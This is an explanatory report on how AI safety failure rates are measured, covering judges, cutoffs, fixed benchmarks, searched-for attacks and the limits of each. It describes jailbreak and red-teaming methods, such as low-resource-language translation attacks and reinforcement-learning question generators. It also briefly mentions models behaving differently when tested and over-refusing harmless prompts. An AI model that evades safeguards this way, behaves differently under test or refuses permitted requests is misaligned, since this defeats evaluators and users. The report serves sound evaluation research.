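# Measuring how often language models behave harmfully: fixed benchmarks, searched-for failures, and false failure rates

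## What a failure rate is and the two ways of obtaining one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce harmful output, such as a workable plan for a crime, a defamatory story written on request, or agreement with a user's delusion. Models that can operate software may also take damaging actions that nobody authorised. Developers, academic researchers and government institutes test for such behaviour and usually report a failure rate, the share of tests in which they judge the model's behaviour harmful. Testing a model with attacks, which are inputs designed to get past its safety training, is called red teaming, and the failure rate in these tests is called the attack success rate (ASR).

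Developers publish these rates in the safety documents that accompany new models, and Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight. According to Kaur, a rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure used to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling protocol. An evaluator can therefore get a different rate from the same model by changing any of the other four, but a reader who sees "4%" in a safety document will probably take it for a property of the model alone.

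### One test from input to rate

A test starts with a test input, a piece of text from a test generator (a person, an algorithm or another language model). The evaluator places the input inside a target prompt, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), any further instructions and any scenario. The model under test, or target model, then produces an output. Models normally pick each next word with some randomness, so a model can refuse a prompt once and fully comply with the same prompt the next time. The evaluator sets how much randomness to allow and how long the output may be.

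A judge then applies the criterion, the written rule for what counts as a failure. The judge can be a person, a filter that looks for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Many judges return a score, so the evaluator also has to choose a cutoff (or threshold), the lowest score that counts as a failure. Bloom, a testing tool released through the AI developer Anthropic (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), scores each test conversation from 1 to 10, and in its published results, a score of 7 or above counts as a failure.

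The last step is to aggregate the results. With one output per test, the evaluator divides the number of failures by the number of tests to get a one-shot rate. If each test has K outputs, the evaluator may instead report the share of tests with at least one failure, called a best-of-K rate.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used framework for comparing attacks, wrote the one-shot version as a formula:

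ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are the test inputs, f_T is the target model producing an output of T tokens (word pieces), y is the harmful behaviour, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The notation covers most of the pipeline, but the target prompt is part of f and has no symbol of its own, which may be one reason readers forget about it.

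An invented example shows how much each step affects the failure rate. Suppose an evaluator sends one model 1,000 harmful requests, with no system prompt and one output each, and a language-model judge scores 40 of the outputs at 7 or higher. The failure rate is 4.0%. The evaluator then changes one step at a time, always starting from this original setup.

| Step changed | Starting choice | New choice | Failures in 1,000 tests | Rate |
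|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 40 | 4.0% |
| Test inputs | 1,000 ordinary harmful requests | 200 of them replaced with requests that defeated another model | 92 | 9.2% |
| Target prompt | No system prompt | System prompt that describes the users as security staff | 70 | 7.0% |
| Sampled output | Up to 500 tokens | Up to 50 tokens | 25 | 2.5% |
| Judge | Language model | Filter for refusal phrases | 110 | 11.0% |
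| Cutoff | 7 | 5 | 65 | 6.5% |
| Aggregation | One output per test | Ten outputs per test, any failure counts | 99 | 9.9% |

The model has the same weights in every row. Most of the new counts are assumptions, but two follow from arithmetic. If the 200 replacement requests produce harmful outputs 30% of the time and the other 800 still do so 4% of the time, the total is 60 + 32 = 92 failures. For the aggregation row, suppose that 100 of the requests each produce a harmful output 40% of the time and the remaining 900 never do. One round then gives about 40 failures. Over ten rounds, each of those 100 requests has a 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, chance of never producing a harmful output, so roughly 99 of them produce at least one. The share of all 10,000 outputs that are harmful is still 4%.

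Published differences are this large or larger. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the number of tokens a model generates could change an attack success rate by up to 30% under the word-matching judges used in earlier work. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents ask before acting, put the same 48 questions to models in five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by as much as 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

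*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on how judges affect failure rates, because it held the outputs fixed and varied only the scoring. On the same 520 answers from one Llama model, one automated judge gave an attack success rate of 1.9% and another gave 7.7%. Moving the cutoff on a five-point scale from 3 to 5 cut a rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

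### Fixed tests and searched-for tests

Evaluators get their test inputs in two ways. In benchmark-based measurement, they run the model on a set of prompts fixed in advance and count the failures. In elicitation-based measurement, they generate, adapt or search for inputs meant to make a model show a given behaviour, and count how often they do. A DeepMind team did this in 2022 by having one language model write questions for another.

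*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary more exactly by treating every method as a probability distribution over prompts and classifying methods by how that distribution depends on the target model. Some methods use only prior knowledge. A researcher, or a language model instructed by a researcher, writes the tests, which are the same for every target model. "Offline" methods learn from answers the target has already given to other prompts. "Online" methods try a prompt on the target and use its answer to adjust the next prompt. In practice, an evaluator can call a measurement benchmark-based if the target's own answers had no influence on which tests it received.

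The two methods can give very different results. Huang and colleagues used an online search on three tasks, including getting a model to disown a correct answer when a user challenges it. With a few thousand queries, the search reached average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77%, while fixed tests from existing benchmarks found few failures or none. Those percentages apply to prompts the search had learned to write, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary users will see. A near-zero score on the fixed tests would also be poor evidence of what a determined user could cause.

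Many evaluations combine the two. HarmBench has a fixed list of 510 harmful behaviours, and each attack method generates its own inputs to try to elicit them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) runs a fixed set of seed prompts unmodified to get a baseline unsafe-response rate, and under attack to get the attack success rate. According to the benchmark's documentation, the two rates should be interpreted together because a system may produce violating responses even without an attack. Bloom generates new scenarios on every run from a configuration file called the seed, and a simulated user adapts to the target's replies. Gupta and colleagues therefore want every Bloom figure cited with its seed. Bloom also has a static mode, which sends identical single-turn prompts to every model.

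A frozen search is the mixed case most likely to mislead. Suppose an evaluator searches for prompts that defeat model A and publishes the successful ones as a benchmark. The set is an ordinary fixed benchmark for a later model B, because B's responses had no effect on which prompts were chosen. But it is a collection of known failures for A, so A was guaranteed a high failure rate, and comparing the two models would make B look better than it should. Fixed sets also go out of date. Huang and colleagues show that models released within a year of one February 2024 test set had almost stopped failing it, although an online search still found failures of the same kind in newer models.

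### Four claims a rate may support

Which method to use depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. A developer close to release mostly wants to know how often harm will occur in use, which requires test inputs distributed like the ones users send. Deliberately hard prompts don't match that distribution, and inputs found by searching for failures match it even less.

Deployment simulation is a method that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built for this claim. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's final reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts the bad replies. The test inputs are fixed in advance, so this is benchmark-based measurement with an unusually good source of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four deployments. In its GPT-5.4 study,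 the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose real rate moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. A baseline built from challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

OpenAI produced this result itself, using a filtered subset of its traffic that excluded business and API customers. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, as a substitute. OpenAI regenerated the last reply in roughly 100,000 of these conversations with five of its models. In a sample of that size, one bad reply corresponds to a rate of 0.001%.

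A different claim, that a behaviour can occur at all, needs only one reproduced and checked example. The rate hardly matters here, and searching is the efficient way to find such an example. Kaur puts this in terms of odds. If a procedure produces a spurious finding with probability ε, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or by 20 when ε is 5%. A clean benchmark result barely changes those odds, because a model that is capable of the behaviour but rarely shows it would probably have passed too. Anthropic has separate tools for searching and measuring. Its auditing tool Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly and may find something unexpected, and Bloom then measures how often a known behaviour appears.

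Security teams tend to care about how well a model resists an adversary with a stated budget. Elicitation can measure this, provided the budget is reported with the rate. Huang and colleagues report success rate and query budget separately for this reason. But the number of queries reflects only part of the resources an attack uses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that two attacks with equal numbers of responses may need very different amounts of computation, because some attacks call auxiliary models or calculate gradients.

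Finally, a rate can show which of two models is safer. A fixed set suits this well, provided that everything else in the pipeline stays the same and neither model was used to produce the set. A search can also work if it uses the same budget for each model. Neither method can separate models when their rates are extreme. Two models that pass every test in an old benchmark look identical, and so do two models that an attack defeats 90% of the time. Kaur formalizes the second case by showing that if a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, its result provides no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

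Even a careful comparison on identical inputs can give the wrong result if the judge mislabels responses. Wan and colleagues applied the same attack to two Llama models. HarmBench's classifier put the failure rate at 4.4% for the older model and 1.9% for the newer one, while OpenAI's moderation classifier reversed the order, with 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

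### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, gives the most developed account of what such comparisons require. It draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to quantify things they cannot observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence.

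An evaluator, on this account, should begin by writing down three things. The success criterion states which outputs count as undesirable for a given request, as an ideal expert would apply it. The goal distribution states which harmful requests the evaluator cares about and in what proportions. The conditions state what the attacker knows, has and may do, including whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target itself or only on some other model. Add the aggregation rule, and together they define an estimand, the exact quantity that the reported rate should estimate. For a one-shot test without an attack it is

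α = P[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from the goal distribution,

where L(P) is the model's output for request P and s is the ideal criterion. In words, α is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful request gets an undesirable answer on a single try. Nobody observes α. The evaluator has a judge in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution, and the failure rate is what comes out.

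Comparing two failure rates therefore means comparing their estimands. The estimands must be comparable, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own estimand.

The paper uses a clinical trial to explain comparability. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40% on the standard one. If both figures are three-year survival rates, the result may well support the new treatment, subject to the usual questions about sample size, side effects and cost. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, no medical journal would accept the conclusion, however many patients took part. More data would narrow the uncertainty around each figure, but the two would still measure survival over different periods.

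Red-teaming papers do publish such comparisons. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack had a reported success rate of 89% and an established attack had one of 31%. The 89% was based on the best of 392 responses per request, and the 31% on a single response per request.

Measurements can be invalid even when their estimands match. The prompts may not represent the goals, or the judge may misapply the criterion, perhaps more for one model's style of answer than for another's. A precise definition is not enough to make a measurement valid. The paper gives the example of an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure this perfectly, but the result would be useless.

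Running the same procedure twice does not guarantee a fair comparison. If the benchmark entered a developer's training data between two versions of a model, the same test no longer measures the same thing in both. A study of toxic speech in Canada, on the other hand, needs different procedures for English and French, but its results can still be comparable as long as both procedures use the same definition of toxic speech.

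NIST, the US standards institute, draws a related distinction in its guidance AI 800-3 between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. The two may differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently.

The framework is explicitly limited in scope. Red teaming that aims only to produce an example of a failure needs no estimand, because one example shows that the failure can occur. Failure rates are also not worthless just because few published comparisons meet the standard. Kaur accepts the critique but argues that benchmarks are informative about a specific and calculable set of claims. That seems right, because a rate with a modest but clearly stated estimand is more useful than one meant to represent "safety".

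### False failures and false failure rates

A false failure is an output that the judge counts as a failure although it does not meet the criterion. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translated harmful requests into languages for which models have little training data. A filter that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%). A language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the reply was counted 4 of 150 (2.7%). Disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, so the researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the three models. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English.

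In this report, a false failure rate is a reported failure rate that is higher or lower than the rate it is supposed to measure. The term is not standard, and it is easy to confuse with three standard measures of the judge. The judge's true positive rate is the share of real failures it counts as failures. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it counts as failures. Its precision is the share of outputs it counts as failures that are real failures.

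False failures and false failure rates do not always occur together. In the study by Wan and colleagues, a human annotator labelled 48 of 1,040 outputs (4.6%) as successful attacks. OpenAI's moderation classifier missed 35 of these and flagged 45 others, for a total of 58 (5.6%). The two rates differ by only one percentage point, yet 45 of the classifier's 58 failures are false by the annotator's labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference rather than as the truth. A rate can also be false without any false failures. The best-of-ten rate of 9.9% in the invented example above could contain no false failures, but it would still be false if someone reported it as the chance of harm from one reply.

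Besides such changes in aggregation, rates can be wrong for several other reasons, one of which is that some test items don't match their labels. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts from a published set against the OpenAI policy the set was supposed to reflect. Complying with one prompt would clearly have violated the policy, seven prompts were borderline, and two were clearly harmless.

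If an evaluator revises a scenario until the behaviour appears and then reports the final version's rate as typical, that rate reflects the revisions as much as the model. The choice of test generator also affects the result, even when no one tunes the scenario this way. Gupta and colleagues had different models play the user against a target with a planted quirk. GPT-5 barely brought the quirk out, with a gap of about 1 point on the ten-point scale between the altered model and the normal one. The gap was around 6 points with the other models.

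Judge errors bias the measured failure rate up or down, depending on how common real failures are, and an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can often correct for this. Small counts are harder to correct for, because the missing information was never collected. Kaur considers a test that finds no failures in 520 prompts, the size of a much-used benchmark called AdvBench. If the question is whether a model fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, this result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence.

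## Measuring with a fixed set of test prompts

To measure with a fixed set, an evaluator chooses categories of harm, writes or collects prompts for each one, and checks that complying with each prompt would meet the criterion. The evaluator then runs the model, judges its answers and aggregates the results, as in any other test. Judging causes many problems too, but mistakes in the first three steps are harder to spot because they are built into the prompts and affect every model tested with them.

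### Building the set

For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of four AI companies into one summary. They used the summary to write a list of behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms, and removed or changed requests that many people would make for good reasons. For example, a request for an encryption function could come from a ransomware author or a developer of security software, and no company is likely to make its model refuse it.

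HarmBench also aimed to include requests where a model would help more than a search engine does. One author searched Google for 20 randomly chosen requests from each of three sets, and could satisfy 55% from MaliciousInstruct, 50% from AdvBench, and none from HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which refer to an attached background text. The samples were tiny, but they suggest that a failure on AdvBench often gives the user little they couldn't already find easily.

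Newer sets are built with more help from language models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It adapts a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, leaving out categories such as privacy that don't suit questions about Wikipedia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then drafted questions that particular Wikipedia pages could answer. Each of the 987 questions comes with a summary of the unsafe answer it is meant to draw out, so a reader can see what would count as a failure.

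HarmBench calculates the attack success rate for one behaviour, one attack method and one target model at a time. If the method is to send each request as written, averaging over the behaviours gives an ordinary benchmark failure rate. The target always picks its most probable next token, so each prompt has one output, and the benchmark misses harmful answers that appear only in some random samples. A harmful attempt counts as a failure even if it is incompetent, such as a keylogger that doesn't work, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its ability. Requiring usable help would give weak models lower rates.

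### Benchmarks in use in 2026

Researchers still use HarmBench (2024) heavily, but two "HarmBench" figures may come from different sets of prompts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) uses a sample of 400 HarmBench prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses 200, leaving out the contextual and copyright behaviours, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists 602.

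Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, collected results on six widely used benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | Content | Models with over 95% safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | Adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories | None of 82 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | Adversarial dialogues written by people | 67 of 77 |
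| HarmBench | 400 | Direct harmful requests | 19 of 77 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Multiple-choice safety questions | None of 29 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | Quick screening in five harm areas | Some of 77 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | Multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to bioweapons | None of 29 |

Scores on these sets don't all measure the same thing. On WMDP, a correct answer counts as unsafe, so the score reflects what a model knows more than how it behaves.

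To separate the models that crowd near 100%, Spagliardi and colleagues borrow item response theory from educational testing. The probability that model m responds safely to item j is

P = σ(a_j · (θ_m − b_j)),

where θ_m is the model's safety ability, b_j is the difficulty of the item, a_j is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. By choosing the most informative items for each model, they closely reproduced the full ranking (a rank correlation above 0.90) with at least 80% fewer items, on every benchmark where that accuracy was attainable. This is a cheap way to rank models, but the share of failures among items chosen in this way is not the failure rate on the full set. The raw scores may also be more informative than they look. In one of the paper's examples, two models score 0.957 and 0.999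 on the Anthropic set. That looks like a near tie, but it means about 43 failures in 1,000 against one.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 186 use predefined, fixed data, 143 test a single exchange instead of a conversation, and 166 rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish more severe from less severe harm.

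### Prompts that are not harmful

For a large comparison of attacks, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI providers, ten in each of 16 categories. Even with no attack applied, these prompts were counted as successful 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% against Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, the rate reached 80 to 94%.

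Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts to see whether the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the prompts. The adult-content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

The ten political prompts, only one of which they consider a clear violation, show how such items get into a benchmark. Most begin with "Can you" or "Could you", and so ask whether the model is able or willing to do something. Llama 3 refused only the clear violation. It replied to some of the other prompts by asking for more details, and to others with generic templates or advice. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a failure would still give it nine failures out of ten.

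Chu and colleagues had reported rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that attacks get past OpenAI's ban on political activities. The size of their error depends on how many of the seven borderline prompts count as violations, because the number of valid prompts ranges from one of the ten if none do to eight if all do. The labels are also one team's reading of a policy that OpenAI has since changed several times.

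According to *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), earlier sets of prompts about malicious code mix requests for code, such as writing a keylogger, with requests for knowledge, such as explaining how one works. If a model refuses to write the program but explains the idea, its failure rate depends on the share of each kind of request in the set. The paper therefore labels each of its 1,554 prompts as a request for code or for knowledge.

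Evaluators could catch many of these items with a check like the one in *Membrane* (2026). Three of its authors, without seeing each other's answers, rated 100 prompts that were meant to be harmless. They rated whether complying would cause real harm, whether the prompt merely looks harmful, and whether a user would plausibly send it. Asking the first two questions separately is useful because a prompt can sound alarming and be harmless. For 97 of the prompts, no rater saw any harm. When borderline ratings counted as harmful, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). An evaluator would do better to use outside raters and to check the harmful prompts as well.

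### Rewording and training data

Even a truly harmful request may be worded unrealistically. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found an unusual number of openly incriminating ones, such as "commit identity theft". The paper argues that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely write like this. If a model has learned to refuse these phrases instead of the underlying request, its failure rate on the benchmark will be too low.

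Some evidence suggests that wording alone can trigger refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested models on two sets of harmless prompts. Several models refused substantially more often on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with similarly built unsafe ones, than on OR-Bench, whose prompts are ambiguous in meaning. Models also seem to differ greatly in how sensitive they are to wording, based on results from the five question formats in DelegationBench. Model rankings may not carry over to new prompts. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), results on three fixed refusal tests had correlations of −0.06, 0.61 and 0.68 with results on generated tests.

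A benchmark with one wording per request also can't show whether failures are concentrated in a few requests or spread across many. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, each in 20 wordings, two models could both fail on 100 of the 2,000 prompts. Model A fails on every wording of five requests and never on the others, while model B fails on exactly one wording of each request. With one randomly chosen wording per request, both models would have an expected failure rate of 5%. But a user who tried every wording would get harmful answers to five requests from A and to all 100 from B. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures this kind of instability with groups of paraphrases, although its prompts are harmless and the errors it counts are refusals.

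Published prompts can also end up in training data, and a model that has learned to refuse those prompts will look safer than it is. HarmBench's rules forbid developers of attacks and defences from tuning on its 410 test behaviours, or on others with the same meaning, but outsiders can't check this when a company keeps its training data secret. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, reports that its training prompts include none from four of the attack test sets it uses. The training data for one of the rival methods in the paper overlap with the tests in topic but not in exact wording. A check for exact wording can miss paraphrases, which a model could also learn from.

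Few studies seem to have directly measured how much leaked prompts lower a safety failure rate. Huang and colleagues found that newer models did well on an older test set but failed under search. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could ordinary safety training on similar prompts, or a search that is good at finding rare failures.

An evaluator can test whether an improvement carries over to unseen prompts by writing new prompts to the same specification and running both sets on an old model and a recent one. Suppose a model from before the benchmark's publication fails on 12% of the prompts in each set, which suggests that the sets are equally hard. If a recent model fails on 2% of the published prompts and 6% of the new ones, then four of the ten percentage points of apparent improvement don't carry over. With 500 prompts in each set, the recent model fails on 10 published prompts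 and 30 new ones, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The test can't show whether the published prompts leaked into the training data or the model was trained on near-copies of them, but in either case a reader can use the 6% as the failure rate on unseen requests.

### Weighting categories by real use

A benchmark's overall rate is an average over categories, and its authors decide, often without meaning to, how much each category counts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* merged HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT (another set of harmful requests), removed 183 near-duplicates with a similarity filter, and added 30 newly written prompts on privacy and self-harm, which none of the three sets covered. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates difficulty across categories, so a model may face much easier prompts on adult content than on hate speech.

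Yu and colleagues propose to correct the mix with data on real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. They take refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and prevalences from the WildChat conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 80.6% of the prompts on sexual content and 84.8% of those on violence and extremism. After weighting, these similar rates become 1.15% and 0.12% of all queries, because sexual requests are so much more common. (A table in the paper's main text swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results. The appendix figures, used here, agree with the formula.)

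According to Yu and colleagues, the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, where every model's rate is multiplied by the same number, but it can fail once the categories are added up. Their own data contain a counterexample:

| Category | Queries per million | Claude 3 Opus: not refused | Claude 3 Opus: expected answers | Llama 3 8B: not refused | Llama 3 8B: expected answers |
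|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 500 | 2.2% | 11 | 10.0% | 50 |
| Hate and toxicity | 1,400 | 9.0% | 126 | 17.8% | 249 |
| Violence and extremism | 7,900 | 17.2% | 1,359 | 20.7% | 1,635 |
| Sexual content | 59,300 | 31.2% | 18,502 | 19.8% | 11,741 |
| All four | 69,100 | 14.9% (plain average) | 19,998 | 17.1% (plain average) | 13,675 |

Opus looks safer on the plain average and is better in three of the four categories, but in use it would answer nearly 50% more of these requests. The result does not depend on WildChat being very accurate. With the other prevalences unchanged, sexual requests would have to be about 15 times rarer, at 0.38% of queries, for the two models to tie.

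Other assumptions look weaker. AIR-Bench scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and its refusal rate counts only the 1s, so "not refused" includes ambiguous answers that may do no harm. The formula also assumes that models treat real requests in a category as they treat the benchmark's prompts, most of which a language model wrote. Real requests for sexual content, for example, may be much milder. A model would then refuse fewer of them, but fewer of its answers would be harmful, so the formula's estimate could be too high or too low. Weighting doesn't correct for this mismatch. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and claim only a rough, qualitative result, which seems about right.

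They also suggest sampling prompts in proportion to real use. The failure rate would then need no weighting, but the set would contain very few prompts from rare categories. At the prevalences above, about seven of 1,000 prompts would be on self-harm.

Frequency also leaves out severity, which Yu and colleagues include by estimating a medium-sized platform's annual copyright liability. They start with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on HarmBench's copyright behaviours under human-written attacks. They multiply it by the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical damages award of $31,591. The result is about $14,000, which they report as $10,000 to give only the order of magnitude. But the award figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, and an expected loss requires the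 ordinary average. If awards follow a lognormal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average and the estimated liability are both about 13 times as high.

Weighting by use can also change what the number measures. In the same paper's test on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of harm is 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the calculation attributes 59% of this use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. A public health agency might want the burden estimate, but the 12.5% rate is more useful to a parent choosing between the two models.

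### What fixed sets do well

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm. They object that fixed tests miss harms that build up over long interactions, that scores tend to improve with general capability, and that a model may behave differently when tested. But they also credit fixed tests with being fast, reproducible and increasingly standardized.

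Because every model answers the same prompts, an evaluator can compare two models prompt by prompt. Suppose model A fails on 40 of 1,000 prompts and model B fails on 60. If the models had answered separate random samples, the difference would be about two standard errors, barely distinguishable from chance. If they answered the same prompts and both failed on 35 of them, then B alone failed on 25 and A alone on five, and the difference is about 3.7 standard errors. This calculation treats the prompts as a random sample from a defined pool. Many sets are hand-picked, and their error bars are then a poor guide to how the models respond to other kinds of requests.

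Anyone can also inspect a published set. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the dating-app question only because Chu and colleagues had released their prompts.

Fixed sets also make it easy to add controls. A model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero, so some benchmarks pair harmful requests with harmless ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) did this for 72 models and found practically no correlation (−0.10) between how often a model carried out harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones. *SSP-Bench*, which used generated prompts, found that models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.84. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98 to 99% on safety but complied with only 78 to 84% of the harmless prompts. Because these results differ so much,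 an evaluator can't assume that a model with a low failure rate is distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and has to measure refusals of harmless requests on the same models.

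## Measuring with generated or searched-for tests

A fixed test set can only reveal failures that its writers thought to test for. A test generator can write far more inputs than people can and aim them at a chosen behaviour, but the failure rate then depends heavily on the generator. The 2022 DeepMind study shows the size of this effect because it put questions from several generators to one chatbot and scored every reply with the same classifier.

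### Four ways to generate questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They also used Gopher to generate the test questions. A smaller classifier, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, estimated the probability that each reply was offensive, and a reply counted as a failure if that probability was 0.5 or more.

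The simplest method was zero-shot sampling, which means prompting a model without giving it examples. The researchers gave Gopher the line "List of questions to ask someone", let it continue, and repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

In few-shot sampling, the prompt also contained five of the earlier questions as examples. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(r/T), where r was its reply's score and T was 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. The failure rate rose to 7.7%.

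For the third method, the researchers fine-tuned Gopher on questions that had already produced offensive replies. They went through the data only once so that the model's questions would stay varied. The new questions produced offensive replies 8.7% of the time.

The last method was reinforcement learning. The generator writes a question, the chatbot replies, and the generator receives a reward of −log(1 − r), which grows quickly as r approaches 1. Training makes highly rewarded questions more likely. Because the generator can end up asking one successful question over and over, the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. They tried three penalty strengths.

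| Test generator | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Similarity of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot sampling | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Weighted few-shot sampling | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on failures | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
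| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The similarity column gives Self-BLEU, which measures how much of a question's wording also appears in the most similar of 1,000 other questions. Higher numbers mean less variety.

### Why neither 3.7% nor 42.3% is the chatbot's failure rate

The 3.7% applies to small talk generated by Gopher, mostly questions about work, school, family, romance and hobbies rather than requests for help with tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. A different prompt gives different questions and a different result. When Perez and colleagues prompted for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number. When they prompted for questions about home addresses, one reply contained an address, which they took as a sign of low risk. That is reasonable for the kind of questions they generated, but someone might still get an address by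 asking in another way.

The 42.3% applies to questions from a generator that had been trained against this very chatbot. Most of it comes from one weakness counted hundreds of times, because 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" If these questions drew harmful answers as often as the others did, training the chatbot to answer them harmlessly would cut the rate from 42.3% to about 9%. They probably drew harmful answers more often, so the true drop would be larger.

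A measure of diversity is useful because the failure rate alone can't distinguish a chatbot with one bad habit from a chatbot with a hundred. It also shows whether a harder test has become narrower, which doesn't always happen. With a smaller version of Gopher as the generator, heavier weighting towards past failures raised the failure rate from 4.3% under zero-shot sampling to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, rose only from 32.5 to 33.7. But the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 4.8% to 36.1%, a change that Self-BLEU doesn't detect. Reading samples or grouping the failures helps reveal such changes. The researchers sorted the zero-shot failures into 100 clusters and found, for example, that the chatbot tended to go along with questions about what it would do if it could escape punishment.

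A generator trained on a classifier's score can also learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. This classifier agreed with human labels on 84.5% of its test data. It gave a high offensiveness score to a reply in which the chatbot said it would try to kill all terrorists if there were no war on terror, but readers could disagree about whether that reply is offensive. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to elicit more such replies, whether or not they are offensive. An evaluator should therefore have people check a sample of the generator's successes, even if the classifier did well on ordinary outputs.

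### Investigator models and auditing tools

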